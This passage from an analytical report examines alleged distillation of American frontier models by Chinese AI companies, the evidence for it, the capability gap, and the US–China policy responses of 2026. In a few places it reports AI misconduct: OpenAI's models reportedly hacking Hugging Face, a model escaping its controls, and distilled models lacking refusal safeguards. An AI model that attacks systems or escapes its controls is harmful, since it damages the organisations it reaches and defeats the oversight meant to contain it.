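A copier may also get a skill without the original model's safeguards. Answers to programming problems can improve a student model's programming, but they don't train it to refuse a request for help with a weapon. Anthropic argued that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's protections. Toner, who leads a Georgetown University research centre and used to sit on OpenAI's board, told the Senate that distillation can't be used to steal a whole model. It lets a developer speed up or skip parts of its own training.

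### What American companies and agencies allege

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek distilling its models, according to Mint's *Why ‘distillation’ has become the scariest word for AI companies*. In February 2026, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs, according to Just Security. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies the same month and accused Alibaba in a June letter to two senators.

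| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets, according to Anthropic | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, politically sensitive questions | February 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use, coding, computer use, vision | February 2026 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use | February 2026 |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks | June 2026 |

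The Alibaba campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June, averaging about 640,000 exchanges a day. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, the online companion to an October 2026 report by the American think tank SCSP, counts at least 44.8 million exchanges through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. The four figures in the table add up to 45.35 million. The difference is probably rounding, since Anthropic described the February campaigns as "over 16 million" exchanges and its separate figures for them add up to 16.55 million.

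SCSP warned that these figures are one company's allegations, which nobody has independently verified. They are also minimums, cover different periods and leave out copying from other American developers.

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how useful they were. Lambert assumed that each contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, for a combined total of 150 to 400 billion for Moonshot and MiniMax. Olmo 3, an open model he had worked on, was trained on about 20 billion tokens of example answers at the stage where such data would be used, and he thought ten times as much would be reasonable. Moonshot and MiniMax could therefore have improved their models meaningfully. On the same assumption, Alibaba collected roughly 290 to 720 billion tokens and DeepSeek less than 4 billion. Lambert expected DeepSeek's use of Claude to have a negligible effect on its next model, although DeepSeek is the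 company most people associate with distillation.

In September 2026 three American security agencies made broader claims. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses the same four companies, along with StepFun and Z.AI, of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy. They also called DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the true cost of the data DeepSeek had distilled.

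*Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (Shepard, 2026) reports that none of the six companies immediately answered Bloomberg's questions about the advisory. A Chinese embassy spokesperson called the advisory a "deliberate attack" on China's AI industry. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports that Alibaba had not replied to the state-run Global Times about the June accusation. In this coverage, the companies have neither admitted the campaigns nor publicly rebutted the accusations in detail.

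### How well the claims stand up

Chinese documents provide good evidence that developers in China train on American models' answers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents for The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and made 10,750 examples in two languages to train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. In another from April 2025, Alibaba's own researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models in languages other than Chinese.

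These projects show that the practice is common and that researchers describe it openly. But they are far smaller than the campaigns Anthropic alleges, and many were meant to improve small models rather than match frontier models.

The agencies' advisory is less reliable on details. It lists models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, so nobody could have distilled either by mid-2025. Both also came out well after the original V3 (December 2024) and R1 (January 2025), though the agencies may have meant the updated versions that DeepSeek released later in 2025. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download. These errors don't refute the main accusation, but they make it harder to trust the advisory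 on which models were used to train which.

That question matters most for Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026. The White House's science policy director, Michael Kratsios, said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model while developing K3, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. The advisory also says Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. Lambert thought the distillation was unlikely to have mattered, given the dates. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* is from June 2026, only weeks before K3's release.

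However, a determined copier can move quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A few weeks might be enough to add Fable 5's answers to a final round of training, but not to base K3 on them.

Soon after K3's release, people noticed that it sometimes identified itself as Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the research group Redwood Research, found this in a significant share of its answers. Lambert attributes this to distillation, because a student model trained to predict a teacher's text also picks up phrases that recur in it, including the teacher's name. K3's use of the name is decent evidence that Claude's writing went into its training, though some of that writing could have come from web pages that quote Claude. It doesn't show which version of Claude Moonshot used, or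 how much K3 improved as a result. Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) pointed to the lack of evidence for the distillation claims, and some emphasised K3's technical innovations.

Kratsios also said Moonshot had bought servers with advanced Nvidia chips that American export controls restrict, and had used more of them in Thailand, probably for training. If so, K3's performance is partly due to computing power that Moonshot wasn't supposed to have, rather than to distillation.

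### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks into one index of capability. SCSP read the best American and Chinese scores off Epoch's chart, so the figures are approximate. The last row compares two individual models and is not taken from the chart.

| Date | Best American score | Best Chinese score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
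| September 2023 | – | – | About 26 points |
| January 2025 | 142 | 139 | About 3 points |
| November 2025 | – | – | About 9 points |
| Mid-2026 (Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3) | 163 | 158 | 5 points |

Between January 2025 and Fable 5 in June 2026, the American score rose by 21 points, or about 1.2 a month. At that rate, the present gap of 5 points equals about four months of American progress, and the gap of 9 points in late 2025 equaled a little over seven.

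Estimates of the time lag are similar. Epoch put open models about four months behind the frontier in May 2026, and the UK's AI Security Institute put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months in July. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* says that Chinese equivalents of new American models and features tend to arrive roughly four to six months later. War on the Rocks, citing Stanford's 2026 AI Index, reports that the gap between the top American and Chinese models on the Arena leaderboard fell from 17% in 2023 to 2.7%.

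These figures may understate how far the followers are behind. Lambert thinks the way Chinese developers approach benchmarks makes them look somewhat closer to the leaders than they are. The comparisons also cover only models that outsiders can test, and a leading developer may have a better one that it hasn't released.

### How much of the catching up is copying

A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Anthropic made the weaker claim that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Toner thought distillation clearly helps but is unlikely to be the only factor, or even the main one. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters much the same, crediting engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

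The agencies inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation was the core of Chinese strategy. Scale is evidence of how much the companies wanted the data, but it doesn't measure how much the data improved their models. The most direct test would be to train the same model with and without the teacher's answers and compare the results. No such test of a leading Chinese model appears to be public. SCSP acknowledged that benchmark scores alone can't show how much of the improvement in Chinese models came from distillation and how much from the companies' own progress.

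The timing fits poorly with the claim that distillation is the main reason the gap narrowed. On Epoch's index, the gap fell from 26 points to 3 between September 2023 and January 2025, but the agencies date the campaigns only from late 2024. The gap then grew in 2025, when the agencies say five of the six companies distilled American models. This evidence isn't conclusive, because Chinese developers may have distilled GPT-4 earlier without anyone reporting it, and the gap might have grown even more in 2025 without distillation.

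Chinese developers have made advances of their own. *The Imitation Trap* says they lead the world in research on making models more efficient, and cites a DeepSeek technique called multi-head latent attention. But Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives a reason to doubt that developers with less computing power discover new methods faster than those with more, which is that many of the most notable innovations came from OpenAI and Google. Followers may therefore keep up largely by reproducing other people's ideas. They can learn those ideas from published papers and new employees as well as from a rival's model, so distillation may not account for much of the imitation that helps them catch up.

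Chip shortages make distillation more attractive. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that a developer can keep the answer to one expensive query to an American model and train on it repeatedly. Lambert compared distillation to renting extra computing power, since the teacher model's owner produces the answers and the copier pays only for what it uses. Anthropic pointed out that copying at scale also requires advanced chips, so a shortage limits distillation as well as encouraging it.

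The blogger Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that training on a frontier model's answers is an excellent way to get a model started on reasoning, but that Chinese companies wouldn't suffer greatly if they lost access to those answers. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* similarly predicts a temporary setback, which would hurt independent developers more than large technology companies with plenty of data. Wildeford, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, is more worried about the long run, because as AI does more of AI research, a copied capability can also help the copier develop its next model, so small gains might compound.

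ByteDance may provide a better test of whether developers need distillation to keep up, because its founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to one report, he wanted to avoid angering the White House. Another paraphrased him as saying that by copying Claude, ByteDance could at best keep closing the gap and would struggle to overtake it. If ByteDance obeys the ban and still keeps pace with Moonshot and Alibaba, distillation probably isn't essential.

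Student models sometimes surpass their teachers, so Zhang's reason doesn't always hold. Lambert recalled a period when Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and he attributed this largely to Anthropic distilling Opus well. He thought Chinese developers were unlikely to pass the American frontier through distillation but didn't rule it out.

Models on sale therefore leak quite a lot of capability. A developer that releases one can expect a Chinese competitor to have something comparable in about four to seven months, though distillation probably contributes less to that speed than other factors do. A model kept private leaks much less because outsiders can't query it. Unlike the state theft discussed earlier, distillation also threatens the commercial part of the prize, because a distilled model can compete for the owner's customers at a lower price.

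### Whether copying has slowed the leaders

Investors saw this danger in January 2025, when R1's success wiped roughly $600 billion off Nvidia's market value in a day, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. The venture capitalist Mike Volpi asked in Mint whether being at the cutting edge was worthwhile if it cost eight times as much as following closely. OpenAI and its partners had announced a plan to invest $500 billion in AI infrastructure a week before Nvidia's fall.

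This was close to the situation in Jordan's argument that nobody would pay to build what everyone could copy, yet the leaders don't appear to have cut back. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would continue with its research plans. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that DeepSeek's model didn't fundamentally change the economics of advanced AI. Anthropic has since agreed a computing partnership with SpaceX, which it expects will substantially increase its capacity. The 21-point rise in the American score also came after the R1 shock. Osmonbekov (2026) wrote in Fortune that the accusation against Alibaba had revived the question of whether a frontier company's advantage is defensible enough for a stock market listing, but in June 2026 Anthropic was still developing new models.

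If the invented numbers in the earlier illustration were right, developers would show more restraint than they have. Sole possession was worth 10 points a month, so a four-month lead is worth 40 points, and racing for it gains 12 points and loses 20. With a seven-month lead, racing gains 21 points, which barely makes it worthwhile. Developers facing leads of this length have kept racing, which suggests that a few months at the front are worth far more to them than in the illustration, or that they expect large rewards that copying can't take away.

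Developers may still benefit from having the best model even if others can copy it through distillation. Customers may pay more for it even if a similar model will be cheap within months, and many will stay with a supplier they trust. A company may also hope that its next model will help it build the one after that faster than anyone can copy. Distillation might even encourage the leaders to hurry, since a model is free of cheap competitors only while it is new.

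This evidence doesn't rule out an effect from copying. The leading developers might have invested even more if nobody could distil their models, and investors may accept a short lead now because they expect governments or better defences to lengthen it. Anthropic complained in its June letter that distillation turns American investment into a "massive subsidy" for the country's rivals. It asked Congress for protection but did not propose that anyone slow down.

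## What companies and governments did about copying

American developers have complained publicly about distillation since January 2025. If leakage leads to coordination, we should see it in how they and their government responded. They mostly tried to stop or deter copying. The United States and China began to cooperate on some AI risks in 2026, but copying doesn't appear to have been one of them.

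| Response | Kind | Status | Aimed at copying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American companies share information about distillation | Joint defence | Under way by April 2026, but limited | Yes |
| US security agencies ask for wider sharing | Joint defence | Advice only | Yes |
| Sanctions on Chinese companies that distil | Harder competition | Proposed in June 2026 | Yes |
| Limits on renting American chips overseas | Harder competition | Adopted in November 2026 | No, at computing power |
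| Chinese countermeasures | Harder competition | Threatened | No, at American restrictions |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Agreement between rivals | Announced, with the details unsettled | No |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Agreement between rivals | Spoken account only | No |
| OpenAI slows its own development | Restraint without agreement | Temporary | No |

### Sharing information about copiers

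By April 2026, competitors OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. They wanted to detect unauthorised copying sooner, identify who was behind it and block those users. They were following the example of cybersecurity firms, which regularly share data on attacks and attackers' methods. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the forum declined to comment. The companies don't appear to have published exactly what they exchange.

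Sharing records helps companies detect copying because a copier can divide its requests among several of them. Suppose each company investigates any group of accounts that sends it more than 100,000 suspicious requests a day. A copier that sends 80,000 a day to each of three companies stays below each company's limit, but the companies would find all 240,000 requests if they compared records.

In their September advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI called for more cooperation against copying. They asked model developers to compare the activity they see with what cloud providers and services that resell access to many models see, and called for information sharing among the US government, private industry and allied nations. According to MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said the campaigns threatened to close the gap with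 American companies. He was asking companies to cooperate to protect an American lead.

The agencies also recommended that companies improve detection and slightly alter the answers they give suspected copiers, so that the answers are less useful for training. Companies would have to be careful with altered answers, because most of the customers they suspect could be innocent. Suppose 100 of a company's 100,000 accounts belong to copiers, and a test catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of honest customers. The test would flag 90 copiers and 999 honest customers. Information from other companies could reduce these mistakes, which gives rivals another reason to work together.

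The three companies share less data about attacks than they might because they aren't sure what antitrust guidance allows. People familiar with the effort told Bloomberg that clearer government guidance would help. Trump administration officials have signalled that they are open to this kind of sharing, and in its 2025 AI Action Plan the administration called for a centre to organise it. If companies hesitate even to share data about attacks, they would probably want explicit government approval before agreeing to slow down.

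None of these measures makes American companies race less against each other. If they work, they will lengthen American companies' lead over Chinese ones and make that lead more profitable. US officials have estimated that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit, according to a person familiar with the findings.

### Sanctions, chips and threats

In 2025, Anthropic banned Chinese-controlled companies from using Claude, but it says some still gained access through fraudulent accounts. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) argues that such defences can't discourage copying, because a copier that gets caught faces no real legal or commercial penalty.

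The article proposes that the US government increase the pressure in three steps. First, the Commerce Department would put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on its Entity List, which would cut them off from most American technology. The president would then authorise the government to sanction the individuals who ran the campaigns and to stop American cloud companies from renting the three developers computing power for training. If the copying continued, the government would freeze the developers' American assets and forbid Americans to deal with them.

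These were still proposals in June 2026, and reports on the November summit between Trump and Xi mention no sanctions for distillation. In May 2025, Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies had recommended that Congress make it a crime to intentionally distil a model in violation of its owner's terms. A year later, Just Security still expected a law of that scope to take time.

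The Entity List may not deter copying much by itself. The Commerce Department added Zhipu AI, now called Z.AI, in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. Yet the NSA, CISA and the FBI allege that by mid-2026 Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens from OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The list's export controls on chips and software don't stop a company from sending questions to a model through someone else's account.

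Sanctions could also provoke China. American AI companies have little business there to lose, so according to the article in Just Security, the more damaging retaliation would likely be limits on exports of critical minerals, which the United States would struggle to replace. The article recommended exempting talks about AI safety, so that putting a Chinese developer on the list wouldn't accidentally end them. It also recommended easing the pressure if the companies made verifiable commitments to stop copying. That could lead to a promise like the one China made about cyber theft in 2015. Such a promise would limit copying but not the development of AI.

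Ten days after the agencies' advisory, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reported that China was warning of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models.

The United States did adopt one new restriction that autumn, on chips. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department acted to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in overseas data centres. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. The rule apparently took effect on the day of the meeting. China again responded with a warning, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even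 as trade, tech disputes linger*, which describes no retaliation.

The rule makes distillation somewhat harder, since copiers need chips too. But it applies to Chinese companies whether or not they copy, and the United States restricted chips long before the distillation dispute. American policy also hasn't cut China off from American chips completely. Bessent said China could still buy Nvidia's H200 chip with a licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

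Some outsiders object to a system that a few American companies control. In July, China launched an organisation with 29 member countries and presented it to the developing world as a way to share AI. Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council that safety measures must not become a way of denying countries technology (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, complained that when OpenAI's models hacked his company in the summer, the safeguards on closed American models blocked his team from using those models for defence. The team used an open Chinese model instead.

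### What the United States and China agreed

AI was on the agenda when Trump visited Xi in Beijing in May 2026, according to Fudan University (2026). The talks became more specific on 20 September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, for about eight hours in New York. Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a way for the two governments to notify each other of incidents such as security threats (Gulf News, *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*).

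Trump and Xi met at the White House four days later. That morning Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed. But the next night the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which the administration now calls "super intelligence", and a channel for communicating about incidents. Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it wasn't clear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other.

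The two governments may have little to tell each other. In October, Lee and Hedlin pointed out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Two bills that might have helped, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act, had stalled in Congress. The main federal agency for testing AI had a budget of only $15 million a year, while its British counterpart had almost $90 million. China's government has more power over its companies, but it divides responsibility among several agencies, and many of the best technical experts work at private institutes that can't demand access to a company's models.

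Even a government with good information might hesitate to use the channel, because a full account of how a model escaped its controls would also show a rival what the model can do. Coe and Vaynman found a stronger version of this trade-off in arms inspections.

Bessent described the dialogue more fully in a speech on 10 November, covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He wanted it to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, and he expected the two countries to share good methods for testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control. The article doesn't mention distillation or any limit on development.

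Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. By then, The Straits Times was reporting that the two sides had agreed "in principle to explore" the incident channel. Chinese state media outlet Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Xi called for more coordination on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control.

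The most specific result came the next day, when Bessent said the presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments would still have to decide which actions count as major and how much human involvement is enough. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

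Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what they would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. Trump told Fox News he was open to moderate safety regulations but not to rules that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. The guardrails could eventually include a limit on development, but nothing public suggests that either president proposed one. The understanding about military decisions would limit how armed forces use AI but not how capable developers make it.

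No account of these meetings lists distillation or stolen models as a subject. Bessent said the presidents didn't discuss an Nvidia-related spying allegation that China had called groundless. Officials may have discussed copying privately, but the 2026 talks produced no announced promise about theft, the main subject of the 2015 accord.

The public accusations of copying didn't prevent the talks either. Bessent met He Lifeng 12 days after the agencies published their advisory. In 1946, by contrast, news of Soviet spying made Americans less willing to share control of the atomic bomb. The comparison is rough, because the 1946 plan would have required the United States to give up its most powerful weapon, while the 2026 talks have so far required very little of the participants.

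### Why the two governments talked

Fear of losing control of AI explains the subjects of the talks better than copying does. A channel for reporting incidents is an obvious response to an event like July's hacking of Hugging Face. Two chief executives took the same concern to the UN Security Council on 23 September, the day before Xi's visit to the White House. Amodei asked for small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then ways for governments to verify one another's commitments, and then a global alert system. Altman asked for fast, shared incident reports, and said that OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again, according to Roytburg.

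Altman's statement is the clearest case of restraint, but copying doesn't seem to have caused it. Axios reported in August that, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks. No leading developer appears to have said it slowed down because rivals would copy the result.

Amodei had made a broader case on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones, was starting to happen across the industry. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

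The second step would be an agreement between rivals, proposed by Anthropic, which says others have copied it on a huge scale. But Amodei's proposals address the danger of AI improving too quickly, and Anthropic has not treated its own vulnerability as useful. Three months earlier, it had asked Congress for protection from Chinese copying. That request is consistent with the proposals if Anthropic believes that a protected lead gives developers time to be careful, as its *Responsible Scaling Policy* implies. This belief is closer to Aschenbrenner's view than to the idea that theft pushes rivals to negotiate.

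The summer's incidents can't be the whole explanation, since AI was already on the agenda in May. American and Chinese officials had also met about AI in Geneva in May 2024, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that November that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The American agencies date the distillation campaigns from late 2024, after the Geneva meeting, so the campaigns didn't start the talks, though they could have influenced them later.

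Trade also gave both governments a reason to get along. They had extended a tariff truce until January 2027, the United States wanted a steady supply of rare earths, and looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September. A dialogue was easy to announce at a summit because it committed neither side to much.

Copying may have contributed indirectly to American interest in talking, by making China a stronger competitor. Berkowitz saw the September deal as an acknowledgement that the two countries are serious competitors. The United States has more reason to want warnings from a country with powerful models than from one without them. But distillation probably wasn't the main reason China caught up, so this indirect effect can account for only part of the interest.

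American leaders still speak as if winning were just as valuable, despite copying. Trump said after the summit that "whoever wins SI wins" (Global Times, *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026). Bessent said that Chinese models were behind AI-based attacks and that the best defence was for American developers to stay at the frontier (Frudd, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, 2026). If distillation helped make those models capable, it has given the United States another reason to race. Cui Fan, a Chinese economist, told Global Times that the United States seemed to want both countries to manage the risks while it kept its technological advantage.

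One year of events can't settle whether theft leads to coordination, because nobody can observe what the United States would have done if China had copied nothing. The talks are also too recent to judge. Within a year or two, the 2015 accord looked less successful than it had at first, and the 2026 agreements could prove more or less important than they seem.

The copying also went mostly one way, so the United States had good reason to defend itself but little reason to offer a truce. That year's events therefore provide little evidence about what would happen if each side had models the other wanted to steal.

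Copying could become more mutual if Chinese developers start keeping their best models private. Lee and Hedlin write that Chinese officials have visited the country's AI developers to discuss restricting the release of their most advanced models. Z.AI and Concordia, a Chinese AI safety organisation, are developing a framework under which a developer would withhold its most dangerous models until someone had reviewed them.
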